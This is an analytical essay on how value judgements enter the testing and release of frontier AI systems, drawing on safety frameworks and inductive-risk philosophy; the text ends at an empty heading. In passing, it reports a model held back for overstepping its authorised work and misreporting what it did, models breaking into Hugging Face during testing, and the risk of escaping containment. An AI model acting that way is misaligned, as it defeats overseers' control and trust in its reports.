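# Value judgements in decisions to release or halt frontier AI systems

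## From test result to decision

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most capable AI model. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised work and for how it told users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

Tests can show how often a model oversteps its instructions, but not how often is too often, which somebody at OpenAI had to decide. Each time developers of the most capable AI systems train or release one, they have to find out what it does and judge whether that is acceptable. Philosophers of science and AI developers disagree about how far anyone can keep these two tasks separate.

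### Systems, tests and safeguards

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its day, together with the tools it runs on, such as a web browser or a terminal for running code. An evaluation is a test or study meant to show what such a system can do, what it tends to do, or what its developer can stop it from doing. In one test of capability, OpenAI had its models attack the Chrome browser and its V8 engine through recently disclosed flaws. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, ran code of the attacker's choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the earlier model, covers tendencies in sections on whether the model obeys restrictions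 and whether it deceives users. It also covers jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

A safeguard is any measure that makes harm less likely or less severe. Developers monitor what models do, confine them to sandboxes (closed computing environments), limit who may use them and train them to refuse certain requests.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking test results to safeguards and to decisions about releasing or halting a model. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve examples. Most of these policies rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. OpenAI's framework has a Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model meets this threshold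 if, given suitable tools and access, it can find unknown security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to use them without step-by-step human direction.

A framework covers all of a developer's frontier systems, whereas a safety case covers one. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting where people will use it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the phrase "acceptably safe". Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The developer states an objective, argues with evidence that the system meets it, and specifies the conditions under which the argument holds. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

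Someone has to set the objective, by deciding what "enough" and "acceptably" mean in these definitions, before anyone can argue that a system meets it. As an illustration only, Buhl and colleagues call a risk unacceptable if the system has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. This is a risk threshold, which, unlike a capability threshold, specifies a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm.

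### Where decisions fall

A developer can stop before there is anything to release. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) notes that developers accept some systems may be unsafe even to create, because someone could steal a poorly secured model and a sufficiently capable one might escape its containment. Before training starts there is no system to test, so evaluators have to forecast from existing models, looking for precursor abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones.

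OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a research stage in sandboxes, an internal stage in which employees use the model for practical work, and an external stage, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. External release can be general, or limited to selected organisations or to part of what the model can do. A developer may also withdraw a model after release if problems emerge in use, but it cannot recall one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) it has published.

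A developer's safety standard can differ between internal use and release. Jain told reporters that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but has an "extremely high bar" for those it ships to users, according to AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a policy written with Californian and European law in mind, covers models that the company has deployed externally and only "in some cases" those it uses internally. Decisions made before general release also matter, since the OpenAI models that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 were still being tested.

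### Five steps

Between a test and any of these decisions lie five steps:

1. Choose which harms to look for.
2. Measure what the system does.
3. Judge whether the measurement supports a claim, such as "this model does not give novices serious help with a biological weapon".
4. Judge the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with safeguards in place.
5. Decide.

Other accounts divide the process differently. Barnett and Thiergart describe current practice as a sequence in which developers assess the ways a system could cause harm, design proxy tasks (safe stand-ins for the dangerous activity), try to get the model to perform them, and act if it succeeds. This sequence goes almost directly from a score to an action, and they object that the assumptions in between usually go unstated. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the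 general standards for managing risk, which divide the process into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. "Risk evaluation" there means comparing a risk with criteria of acceptability, not running a test. An organisation sets those criteria during planning, before it has results. The order matters because a developer that sets the criteria after seeing the score can choose them to fit it.

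Choosing which harms to test for requires judging which ones matter, as well as answering the hard factual question of which harms a system could cause. Even the meaning of "risk" depends on what people value. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) adopts a definition of risk as uncertainty about, and severity of, an activity's consequences "with respect to something that humans value". Developers' frameworks concentrate on catastrophe, which Buhl and colleagues illustrate with tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A harm that affects millions of people slightly could fall outside such a framework, however well anyone measured it.

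Much of measurement is factual, but choosing the size of a study also involves a value judgement. In a hypothetical study, 50 novices attempt a laboratory task with a model's help and 50 attempt it without. Five of the first group finish, and three of the second. Those counts are facts, but someone chose 100 participants over 1,000, and the study itself cannot measure how much a more precise answer would be worth. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends weighing what an evaluation would reveal against its burden on the developer, relative to the developer's size and capacity.

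In the third step, evaluators move from the counts to the claim about biological weapons. In the invented study, 10% of the novices with the model succeeded, compared with 6% of those without it. With groups this small, a standard 95% interval for the difference runs from about 8 percentage points in favour of the unaided group to about 16 in favour of the aided group. The data are therefore compatible both with a model that gives novices no help and with one that more than triples their chances of success.

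According to Barnett and Thiergart, a poor score on a laboratory task used as a proxy for a dangerous one is reassuring only if three factual assumptions hold. Evaluators must have thought of every relevant route to harm, they must have drawn out the model's full ability, and success at the proxy must be necessary for success at the dangerous task. If a malicious user could build a weapon with the model's help without the model being able to do the proxy task, failure at the proxy proves little. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might justify these assumptions where the worry is human misuse, but see no clear way to do so for systems acting on their own, which may find routes that no human would take.

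Two other parts of the third step are judgements of a different kind. Someone must decide how much help counts as "serious" and, because the evidence is never complete, how much evidence is enough to assert the claim. The main dispute is whether the second judgement must depend on how bad a mistake would be, as proponents of the argument from inductive risk claim, or can rest on scientific standards alone.

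If the evaluators conclude that the model helps a little, the residual risk depends on how many people would try to misuse it, how often the safeguards would fail to stop them, how much the model would improve their chances of success, and how many people a successful attempt would kill. Each of these quantities has a true value, even if nobody knows it well, and together they yield an expected number of deaths. An estimate of that number doesn't settle whether it is tolerable. Lowering it also has drawbacks, which may affect people other than those it protects. OpenAI tightened GPT-6.2's restrictions on high-risk cybersecurity requests and acknowledged, as Infobae reported, that this limits some legitimate research into software flaws.

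After judging a model's risk tolerable, a developer must still decide whether to release it. In this final step it can also consider the model's benefits, its revenue, the law and what rivals are about to do. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and its competitor Anthropic was days away from its stock-market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Either fact could influence a company's choice of release date, though neither affects whether the model can break into a browser.

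Developers also have to decide what to do when the evidence stays unclear. Barnett and Thiergart would halt development of high-risk systems unless the assumptions behind the tests hold with very high probability. A developer that proceeds unless a test reveals danger puts the burden of proof on those who would halt. Developers cannot choose between these defaults from facts about the model alone.

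In practice, developers go through the steps from test result to decision more than once. Infobae reported that the GPT-6.2 models did worse against jailbreaks than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, and that OpenAI responded by adjusting what the GPT-6.2 models refuse. After a change like that, evaluators have new behaviour to measure.

### Epistemic and non-epistemic values

An epistemic value is a consideration that bears on whether a claim is true or well supported. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* gives predictive accuracy, scope, simplicity and coherence with accepted theories as examples. A non-epistemic value is a moral, social, political or commercial consideration. An evaluator might repeat a test for an epistemic reason, such as an erratic score on the first run, or for a non-epistemic one, such as the concern that an error could lead to deaths.

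Epistemic values call for judgement as well. A researcher fitting a curve to data may have to choose between a simple curve that fits loosely and a complicated one that fits closely, and there is no universally accepted formula for choosing. Philosophers mostly regard this sort of judgement as harmless.

The value-free ideal is the view that non-epistemic values should not affect how scientists judge whether evidence supports a claim. It is most attractive where a sponsor has money at stake, as tobacco and drug companies have had in research on their own products. Frontier developers likewise run many of the tests on their own models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Max Weber, separates choosing a research problem, gathering evidence, accepting a hypothesis and applying the result, and the ideal applies only to the middle two. In the five steps, it covers measurement, the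 move from measurement to claim, and the factual estimate within the judgement of residual risk, but not the choice of harms or the final decision. A defender of the ideal can therefore accept that releasing a model is entirely a moral and commercial act.

The ideal concerns what scientists should do. Philosophers call the separate claim that scientists can do it the value-neutrality thesis. Someone who doubts that evaluators can ever fully exclude non-epistemic values might still want them to try.

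Elliott reports in *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal* that most philosophers of science now reject the ideal in its usual formulation. He rejects that formulation too, but argues that "value-free" covers several different views, some of which may survive. Much depends on what counts as a value. Elliott and the philosopher Heather Douglas, both critics of the ideal, agree with its defenders that an evaluator is biased, and wrong, if she adjusts a score because her employer wants to release the model. But they allow scientific reasoning to include beliefs about what is desirable, for example that public health tends to matter more than short-term profit. Other critics, including Helen Longino, doubt that anyone can cleanly separate scientific values from political ones, since a preference for simple theories can bring political assumptions with it.

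### Decisions, criteria and evaluations

People who call AI safety testing "value-laden" may mean that release decisions involve non-epistemic values, that release criteria do, or that evaluations do. Arguments for one of these claims are often mistaken for arguments for another.

Almost nobody denies that decisions to release or halt an AI system involve value judgements. Two directors of a company can accept the same estimate of a model's risk and still disagree about releasing it, because one cares more about the security researchers it would help.

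A release criterion is a stated condition that a system must meet before its developer makes it available. Many criteria rest on thresholds in technical language, which makes the value judgements behind them easy to miss. OpenAI's Critical threshold, for example, describes a skill at finding and exploiting flaws, and an engineer could check a model against it without making a moral judgement. But somebody chose that level of skill over a lower one, and decided that crossing it would require stronger safeguards rather than end the project. Buhl and colleagues want developers to give this reasoning openly, by explaining why following their framework avoids unacceptable risk as well as showing that they followed it. A developer that copies its limit from a statute still relies on a value judgement, in this case one made by lawmakers.

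The claim about evaluations is the most disputed, partly because it has a mild reading and a strong one. On the mild reading, values shape which harms evaluators test for, which defenders of the value-free ideal accept. Budgets are an awkward case because money affects how much evidence evaluators gather, but a defender could presumably accept a small study if evaluators report its uncertainty honestly. On the strong reading, the judgement that the evidence supports a claim depends partly on non-epistemic values, which contradicts the ideal.

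The strong reading does not follow from the claims about decisions and criteria. A city needs values to decide at what concentration of lead it will shut off a water supply, but a chemist can measure the lead without consulting those values. The chemist's accuracy also does not make the city's limit a scientific finding. How far an AI evaluation resembles the chemist's measurement depends on what the evaluators report. "Five of the 50 novices with the model finished the task" is close to such a measurement, but "This model does not give novices serious help with a biological weapon" is not, or at least not obviously, close to one.

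## The argument that evaluators cannot avoid value judgements

An evaluator who counts successful novices and then claims that a model gives them no serious help has decided that the evidence is good enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued that nobody can decide this without judging how bad it would be to be wrong. His paper *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) is the source of what is now called the argument from inductive risk. Inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence.

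### Rudner's premises

Rudner thought little of the arguments then on offer, which appealed mostly to the choice of research problems or to scientists' personal preferences. The value-free ideal already allows for the first, and its defenders urged scientists to resist the second. Rudner wanted to show that value judgements belong to the work itself, so that a scientist makes them "qua scientist", in the capacity of a scientist. His argument runs as follows:

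1. No evidence ever makes a scientific hypothesis certain.
2. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
3. How much evidence is enough to accept a hypothesis depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
4. Therefore scientists, as scientists, make value judgements.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Because some doubt always remains, accepting a hypothesis means deciding that the doubt is small enough. To support the third premise, Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. Suppose an inspector is 95% sure that each is fine. She might reasonably ship the buckles and hold back the drug, even though her evidence is equally strong in both cases.

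Rudner found the same judgement in ordinary statistics. A researcher who tests for an effect at the 5% significance level accepts that, where no effect exists, one test in 20 will still appear to find one. Rudner quoted a statement from a textbook of the time that there was "nothing sacred" about the customary levels. A researcher who picks 1% over 5% is choosing a lower rate of false alarms, and what rate is acceptable depends on how harmful a false alarm would be. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had not required a higher one.

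Rudner's argument was not about how scientists actually think, which he left to sociologists and psychologists. He thought scientists would become more objective by stating the value judgements they make, since judgements made unconsciously go unchecked.

The best-known objection is to the second premise. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave accepting them to others. Rudner had anticipated this objection, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 4% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 4%, and must have judged the evidence for that figure to be good enough. Rudner's answer works only if stating a probability amounts to accepting a hypothesis about it, which a defender of Jeffrey can deny.

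Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, split the third premise into two claims and reject both. The first is that scientific standards alone cannot settle how much evidence is enough, and the second is that social values may legitimately settle it. In their view, scientists may reasonably disagree because they can always be wrong, but it doesn't follow that they need moral values to settle the disagreement. If scientific standards couldn't settle it, they add, social values would make matters worse, because people have no shared way of resolving disputes about social values. They also point out that a significance level only helps a researcher decide whether a pattern in the data is real, whereas scientists accept a theory after many studies using different methods have ruled out the alternatives.

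These objections are most persuasive where scientists can wait. Uygun Tunç and Tunç expect scientific disagreements to give way to consensus eventually, but a developer with a finished model has to decide whether to release it before then, and withholding it is also a decision. Uygun Tunç and Tunç treat policy advice, and possibly research done at speed, as the settings where a narrower version of Rudner's argument has some force, and testing a model before release resembles both.

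### The cost of each mistake

Rudner's third premise can be made exact with a little arithmetic. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, R the cost of releasing it if it is dangerous, and W the cost of withholding it if it is safe. The two correct decisions, releasing a safe model and withholding a dangerous one, count as costing nothing. Releasing then has an expected cost of p × R, and withholding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W. Releasing is the cheaper choice when

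p × R < (1 − p) × W

which rearranges to

p < W / (W + R).

Suppose one director thinks releasing a dangerous model would be 99 times as bad as withholding a safe one. With R = 99 and W = 1, she should release the model only if p is below 1%. A second director thinks it would be nine times as bad, so with R = 9 and W = 1, his cut-off is 10%. If the evaluators estimate p at 4%, she should vote to withhold the model and he should vote to release it. At that estimate, withholding becomes the better choice once R exceeds 24 times W.

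The rule simplifies the decision by putting deaths and lost revenue on a single scale, allowing only two options, and assuming that the decision-maker wants to minimise expected loss. Someone especially averse to catastrophe would want a lower cut-off than the formula gives.

The formula also keeps p separate from R and W, so a defender of the value-free ideal can accept all of it. On her view, the evaluators estimate p and the directors supply R and W, so only the directors make value judgements. The rule supports Rudner only if it applies to the evaluators' assertion that a model is safe as well as to the decision to release it. Whether it does depends partly on how the company works. If the directors release anything that the evaluators call safe, calling a model safe has the same consequences as releasing it, and the evaluators need their own cut-off for p. If the directors see the estimate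 of 4% and weigh it themselves, the evaluators may not need one.

### Counting tumours

Even the second arrangement assumes that evaluators can arrive at p without making value judgements. Heather Douglas denied this in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Rudner had considered only the end of an investigation, when a scientist accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Douglas argued that scientists can also make harmful mistakes earlier, when they choose a method, describe the data or interpret them. She thinks they have to weigh any harm they can foresee from such mistakes.

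Her examples come from research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant. In a study that became central to its regulation, Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical dosed rats with dioxin for two years, then examined slides of the females' livers for tumours. Two further groups later re-read the same slides. Robert Squire did so in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and a panel of seven pathologists did so in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. Douglas gives the number of rats that each reading found to have tumours, benign or malignant (percentages added here):

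| Daily dose (nanograms per kg of body weight) | 1978, Dow Chemical | 1980, for the EPA | 1990, for the paper industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 86 (10%) | 16 of 86 (19%) | 2 of 86 (2%) |
| 1 | 3 of 50 (6%) | 8 of 50 (16%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| 10 | 20 of 50 (40%) | 27 of 50 (54%) | 9 of 50 (18%) |
| 100 | 34 of 50 (68%) | 33 of 47 (70%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |

The pathologists disagreed about which abnormal patches of tissue to call tumours. Nobody had repeated the experiment between readings. The 1990 panel had a newer classification system but still could not agree on some slides, so it settled those by majority vote. Its lower tumour counts led Maine to relax its dioxin regulation.

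A pathologist who calls every borderline patch harmless will miss some tumours and make dioxin look safer than it is, while calling them all tumours will make it look more dangerous and may lead to needless regulation of industry. Douglas argues that a pathologist who knows this has to consider which mistake would be worse.

Hiding the dose from the pathologists would not solve the problem. Dioxin at the two higher doses, where most of the borderline cases occurred, also poisoned the liver in ways visible under the microscope, so the pathologists could tell which slides mattered most to regulators. Their strictness would largely cancel out in a comparison of dosed and undosed rats if they were equally strict with every slide and borderline cases were spread evenly among the groups.

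In all three readings, rats on the two higher doses had significantly more tumours than undosed rats, and rats on the lowest dose did not. The readings differ in the size of the effect: at 10 nanograms, the excess over the undosed rats was about 30 percentage points in 1978, 35 in 1980 and 16 in 1990. The table can't establish that anyone's values caused these differences. The industry panel counted the fewest tumours, but it was using the newer classification, and toxicologists employed by a chemical company had counted far more in 1978. Douglas's claim is about how pathologists ought to handle doubtful slides, so it requires only that some slides are doubtful and that the consequences of how they are classified are foreseeable.

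The choice of method raises the same issue. For a study of a given size, a stricter significance level means fewer false alarms but more missed effects. A larger study would reduce both, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million when Douglas was writing. If the model in the hypothetical study of novices and biological weapons really did raise their success rate from 6% to 10%, a study with 50 people in each group would find a significant difference only about one time in ten. An evaluator who reports "no significant help" after such a study has guarded carefully against false alarms but has done very little to avoid missing a real effect.

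The stakes in the dioxin research were largest at the interpretation stage. None of the three readings showed a significant increase in tumours at 1 nanogram, which could mean that dioxin is harmless below some threshold. It could also mean that 50 rats were too few, since a study of that size can't detect a one-percentage-point rise in cancer. There was biological evidence for a threshold, because nearly all the livers with tumours at the higher doses also showed signs of poisoning, and the tumours may have grown as the damaged livers regenerated. Countries that assumed a threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States. Unlike the pathologist with a doubtful slide, a toxicologist can decline to choose by saying that the study can't distinguish between the two interpretations, but the regulator would still have to choose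 a limit.

Douglas applies her argument to only some of science. When scientists have almost no doubt, the consequences of error hardly matter, and research into something like the coherence of atom beams may have no practical consequences to weigh. Where she thinks the argument applies, she regards values as necessary to good reasoning. In a passage from her 2009 book that Uygun Tunç and Tunç quote, she calls the use of values "part of an ideal for scientific reasoning".

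### Direct and indirect roles

If values may influence how a pathologist reads a slide, she could see whatever she wants to see. Douglas guards against this by distinguishing two roles for values. Values play a direct role when they are the reason for a choice, as when a scientist refuses to experiment on people without their consent. Douglas accepts this role in choosing research problems, ruling out unethical methods and deciding how to use results. Values play an indirect role when they help a scientist decide how much evidence to require, given how serious the consequences of a mistake would be. Within scientific reasoning Douglas allows only the indirect role, writing in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that values "cannot act in place of evidence".

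An evaluator uses values indirectly when she wants more tests before calling a model safe, because people could die if she is wrong, and directly when she calls it safe because the company needs the revenue.

Douglas lets values affect how much evidence an evaluator requires but not take the place of evidence, and an observer may struggle to tell which is happening. An evaluator who wants the release to go ahead could say that delay would do great harm, and that she therefore needs overwhelming evidence before calling the model dangerous. She would be following Douglas's rule, at least formally. Uygun Tunç and Tunç argue that the distinction fails, and that setting standards of evidence by social values invites wishful thinking.

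Under the release rule, the distinction still seems to constrain evaluators somewhat. When p is 4%, a person can favour release while holding that a dangerous release is 20 times as bad as a needless delay. When p is 50%, she can favour it only if she holds that the delay is worse, which few people would say in public about a model that might help to kill thousands. The stronger the evidence of danger, the more extreme the values she must state to justify release. If her values could count directly as evidence, they would face no such limit, because they could lower p itself. But this check works only if she says how bad she thinks each error would be.

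### Classifiers and opaque models

Engineers who build classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories, have to put numbers on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a hospital's classifier sorts scans into cancer and not cancer, and 10 of 1,000 patients have cancer. A program that clears all 1,000 is right 99% of the time but misses every cancer. To avoid this, engineers can assign a larger penalty to a missed cancer (a false negative) than to a false alarm (a false positive), and train the program to minimise the total penalty instead of the number of errors.

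Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, argues that the training data can't determine how much weight to give each kind of error. His main example is a bank that wants a model to approve or reject credit applications. A bank keen to take financial risks will be more concerned about turning away good customers than about lending to bad ones, while a cautious bank will have the opposite priority. Their models will therefore end up with different parameters even when trained on the same data. Rudner placed the value judgement at the point of accepting a finished hypothesis, but here it shapes the model before anyone decides whether to accept it. Similarly, a developer training a classifier to block dangerous requests to a chatbot has to decide how many harmless requests it is willing to block.

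Karaca also thinks Douglas goes too far. He argues that once engineers have chosen the test data and the measure of performance, checking how well a model's answers match the correct labels is a purely factual matter. Deciding whether the match is good enough for the intended use again requires a value judgement. This seems right if we take the labels as given. But if pathologists supplied them by reading slides, all the doubts about the rat livers would apply to the labels too.

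Sullivan discusses a dispute over labels in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*. Researchers looking for racial bias in US police stops had records of each driver's race as the officer perceived it. They suggested that a third party judging from the driving licence photograph might make fewer errors. Sullivan argues that deciding what counts as an error here already involves social and political views about race.

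Her main subject is opacity, the difficulty of understanding how a complex model reaches its results. She argues that when a mistake would do more harm, scientists need more evidence from outside the model that the patterns it has found exist in the world, and a better understanding of what the model is responding to. She compares two image classifiers that are built in roughly the same way and are about equally opaque. One distinguishes melanomas, a type of skin cancer, from healthy moles. Its makers say the other can infer people's sexual orientation from their faces, and they offered it as support for a theory about the origins of sexual orientation.

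Doctors already had good reasons to think that a mole's appearance indicates cancer. But the link between facial structure and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial, and people have used similar theories about faces to justify racism and eugenics. Sullivan concludes that the sexual orientation model needs much stronger external support. Closer inspection supported her caution, since the model relied heavily on superficial features such as make-up and hairstyle.

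The comparison is less clean as evidence for inductive risk than it looks, because the two classifiers differ in how much independent science supports them as well as in how much harm an error could do. Weak scientific support would be a reason for suspicion even if an error could hurt nobody. Sullivan is also writing about when a model helps scientists explain something, and she sets aside the question of when to deploy one. Still, her recommendation applies fairly naturally to frontier systems, which are also opaque. An evaluator who can't see why a model passed a test has reason to look for support beyond the test score and, on Sullivan's view, should look harder when the possible harm is greater.

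### Whether the evaluator must set the standard

If Rudner and Douglas are right that evidence alone never determines how much evidence is enough, someone has to set the standard, but that doesn't mean the evaluator must. Courts, which Douglas uses as an example of an institution that tries hard to avoid false positives, separate setting the standard from applying it. A juror decides whether the evidence proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but she did not choose that standard, and she can apply it even if she thinks it too lenient or too strict.

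Douglas argues that scientists can't hand over the responsibility so easily. Society holds people answerable for harm they could have foreseen, which is why reckless driving is a crime. She sees two ways scientists might be exempt. The search for truth might outweigh everything else, but nobody seems to believe this, given that governments restrict experiments on human beings and cancel expensive research projects. Alternatively, someone else might take over weighing the consequences of error.

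She rejects this second possibility on practical grounds. Because scientists make consequential choices throughout a project, an overseer would have to follow the work at every stage and have the authority to change it. She predicts that scientists would resent this and think less about consequences themselves. Outsiders would also miss errors that only the scientists could recognise. Before the first atomic test in 1945, several physicists realised that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe worked out that the probability was tiny. Few people outside Los Alamos could have thought of the danger, let alone calculated its probability.

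The example supports only part of Douglas's conclusion. It shows that physicists had to look for the possible error and estimate its probability. But Bethe's expertise gave him no special authority to decide whether a given probability of destroying all life was low enough to go ahead. Douglas also predicts that scientists would resent overseers, but she offers no evidence for this.

Her point about choices made throughout a project is harder to answer. A board can tell evaluators in advance how much evidence it wants before they call a model safe. But it can't anticipate every ambiguous result, any more than the EPA could have anticipated each patch of liver, so some of these choices will fall to whoever is looking at the data.

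Even then, evaluators need not rely on their own values. Karaca's engineer uses the bank's relative weighting of errors, whether or not he agrees with how much risk it accepts. A board could likewise tell its evaluators to treat a missed danger as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and they could apply that ratio to doubtful cases as they arose. They would need judgement to apply it, as a juror does with reasonable doubt, but the board would do the moral weighing. The arrangement would still not meet the value-free ideal, because a non-epistemic value would affect which claims the evaluators accepted.

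In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele concedes that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but maintains that, for practical reasons, scientists who advise policy makers must still make value judgements. One reason is the form in which they have to communicate their results. An evaluator who has to tell a board "safe" or "not safe" is in much the same position. If the board has never said how it weighs a mistaken "safe" against a mistaken "not safe", she must either choose a standard herself or use a convention such as the 5% significance level, which nobody chose with her model in mind.

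## The argument that evaluators can report evidence and leave values to others

An evaluator could give the board a probability that the model is dangerous, rather than a verdict of "safe" or "not safe", and let the directors apply whatever standard they think right. Richard Jeffrey proposed this division of labour for science in general three years after Rudner's paper, and later defenders of the value-free ideal have mostly tried to extend or repair his proposal.

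### Probabilities instead of verdicts

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed with Rudner that the right standard of evidence depends on how serious a mistake would be, but concluded that scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses. A hypothesis usually has many uses, and a mistake is more serious in some than in others, so no single decision to accept or reject it can suit them all.

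His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. A physician wants it for children and a veterinary surgeon wants it for pet monkeys. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the probability of contamination is 0.5%. The physician thinks using a contaminated batch would be 999 times as bad as wasting a good one, so by the release rule her cut-off is 0.1%. The vet thinks it would be 49 times as bad, so his is 2%. He should therefore use the vaccine and she shouldn't. A scientist who simply declares the batch clean or contaminated will lead one of them to the wrong decision. Applying the physician's stricter standard to both would make the vet reject a batch he should use. If the scientist reports the 0.5% probability instead, both can decide correctly.

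This difficulty is easy to miss in Rudner's factory examples because everybody knows what a belt buckle is for. A finding about what an AI model can do is more like the vaccine, because it bears on whether to publish the weights, whether to give access to a few vetted security researchers, and how closely to watch the company's own staff. A 4% chance that the model is dangerous might be tolerable for one of these decisions and intolerable for another.

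Jeffrey also denied that acting on a hypothesis means accepting it. A skater who is 80% sure that the ice will hold has to either skate or stay on the bank. If skating would be as good for her as falling in would be bad, she should skate, since the expected value, 0.8 − 0.2, is more than zero. She would then be acting on the hypothesis that the ice will hold while still only 80% sure of it.

Rudner objected that reporting a probability already means accepting a hypothesis about it. Jeffrey replied that it is not a scientist's job to accept hypotheses, including hypotheses about probabilities. This is consistent, but it leaves unclear what a scientist is doing when she writes "4%" in a report. Jeffrey counted the objection among the strongest against his view, and added that such difficulties might defeat his account without saving Rudner's.

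A defender of Jeffrey can strengthen the argument somewhat by having evaluators report a range. Suppose the evaluators are confident only that the true figure lies between 2% and 6%. Wherever it lies in that range, the director with a cut-off of 1% will withhold the model and the director with a cut-off of 10% will release it. Only a director whose cut-off falls between 2% and 6% needs a more precise estimate, and she can ask for one. Rudner's objection still applies, because the evaluators have to judge that the range is wide enough, but that judgement has much less effect on the decision.

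*Inductive risk* (2022) applies the argument to an idealised scientist who handles probabilities perfectly. It concludes that inductive risk doesn't force her to use moral or political values in any way that violates the value-free ideal, but that in some cases she ought to use them.

A more basic problem is that real evaluators may have no probability to report. Jeffrey admitted that his view presupposes a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports probabilities, and that it would be hard to put into practice even with one. He also noted that the most influential statisticians of his day thought that in many cases no probability could be justified. The probability that a new kind of AI model will help somebody kill thousands of people looks like one of those cases.

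For decisions without such probabilities, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed the minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Directors who applied it directly to a release would withhold any model whose release could do more harm than withholding it could, unless the evidence ruled that harm out entirely. Jeffrey thought the rule too extreme in its caution to be useful as a general policy. He allowed that it might be right under some conditions, but said nobody had worked out what those were.

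### Levi's standards for belief

Isaac Levi agreed with Rudner, against Jeffrey, that scientists accept hypotheses, but he denied that they need value judgements to do so. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, summarises Levi's objection as being that Rudner failed to distinguish decisions about how to act from decisions about what to believe. In Levi's view, only decisions about how to act presuppose value judgements, and a scientist, as a scientist, has to decide only what to believe.

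Levi thought that inquiry has values of its own, which a scientist's tolerance for different errors can express, so he didn't think belief was entirely free of values. Seidenfeld's *A retrospective on Isaac Levi* describes the theory in Levi's *Gambling with Truth* (1967), in which an inquirer wants her conclusion to be both true and informative. These aims conflict. For example, "The model gives novices no help, a little help or a lot" is certainly true but uninformative, because it rules nothing out.

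The inquirer lists the k possible answers to her question, gives each a probability, and then considers which to reject. Keeping an answer open raises the probability that her conclusion is true by the probability of that answer, and reduces how informative the conclusion is by 1/k. Levi's index of boldness, b, is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how much she values information relative to truth. She should reject every answer whose probability is below b/k and believe that the truth is among the rest.

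Suppose an evaluator gives a probability of 70% to "no help", 25% to "a little help" and 5% to "a lot of help". With three possible answers, her conclusion depends on b as follows:

| Boldness (b) | Rejects answers below | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Any of the three |
| 0.3 | 10% | No help or a little |
| 0.9 | 30% | No help |

As Levi wanted, this calculation leaves out deaths and revenue. But the evidence doesn't determine b, so a follower of Rudner will ask why an evaluator studying biological weapons should be as bold as one studying beetles. The conclusion also depends on how the evaluator divides up the question. At a boldness of 0.7, with three possible answers, she rejects any with a probability below about 23% and concludes that the model gives no help or a little. If she had asked only whether it helps, the two answers would have had probabilities of 70% and 30%, and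 with a cut-off of 35% she would have concluded that it doesn't. The obvious reason for distinguishing a little help from a lot is that a lot could kill more people. A defender of the value-free ideal can accept that values influence the choice of question, but the example shows how much that choice can affect the answer.

Levi's later work also made it harder for him to separate belief from action. Seidenfeld explains that, for Levi, a person's full beliefs determine which possibilities she takes seriously in every decision, including practical ones. Someone who fully believes that a model gives no help treats this as certain, although she may reopen the question later. An evaluator who adopted that belief when its probability was 70% and then sat on the release committee would be ignoring a 30% chance of harm. She could keep the belief for her research and give the committee the probabilities,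 but the committee would then be relying on Jeffrey's method, not Levi's.

### Hedged claims

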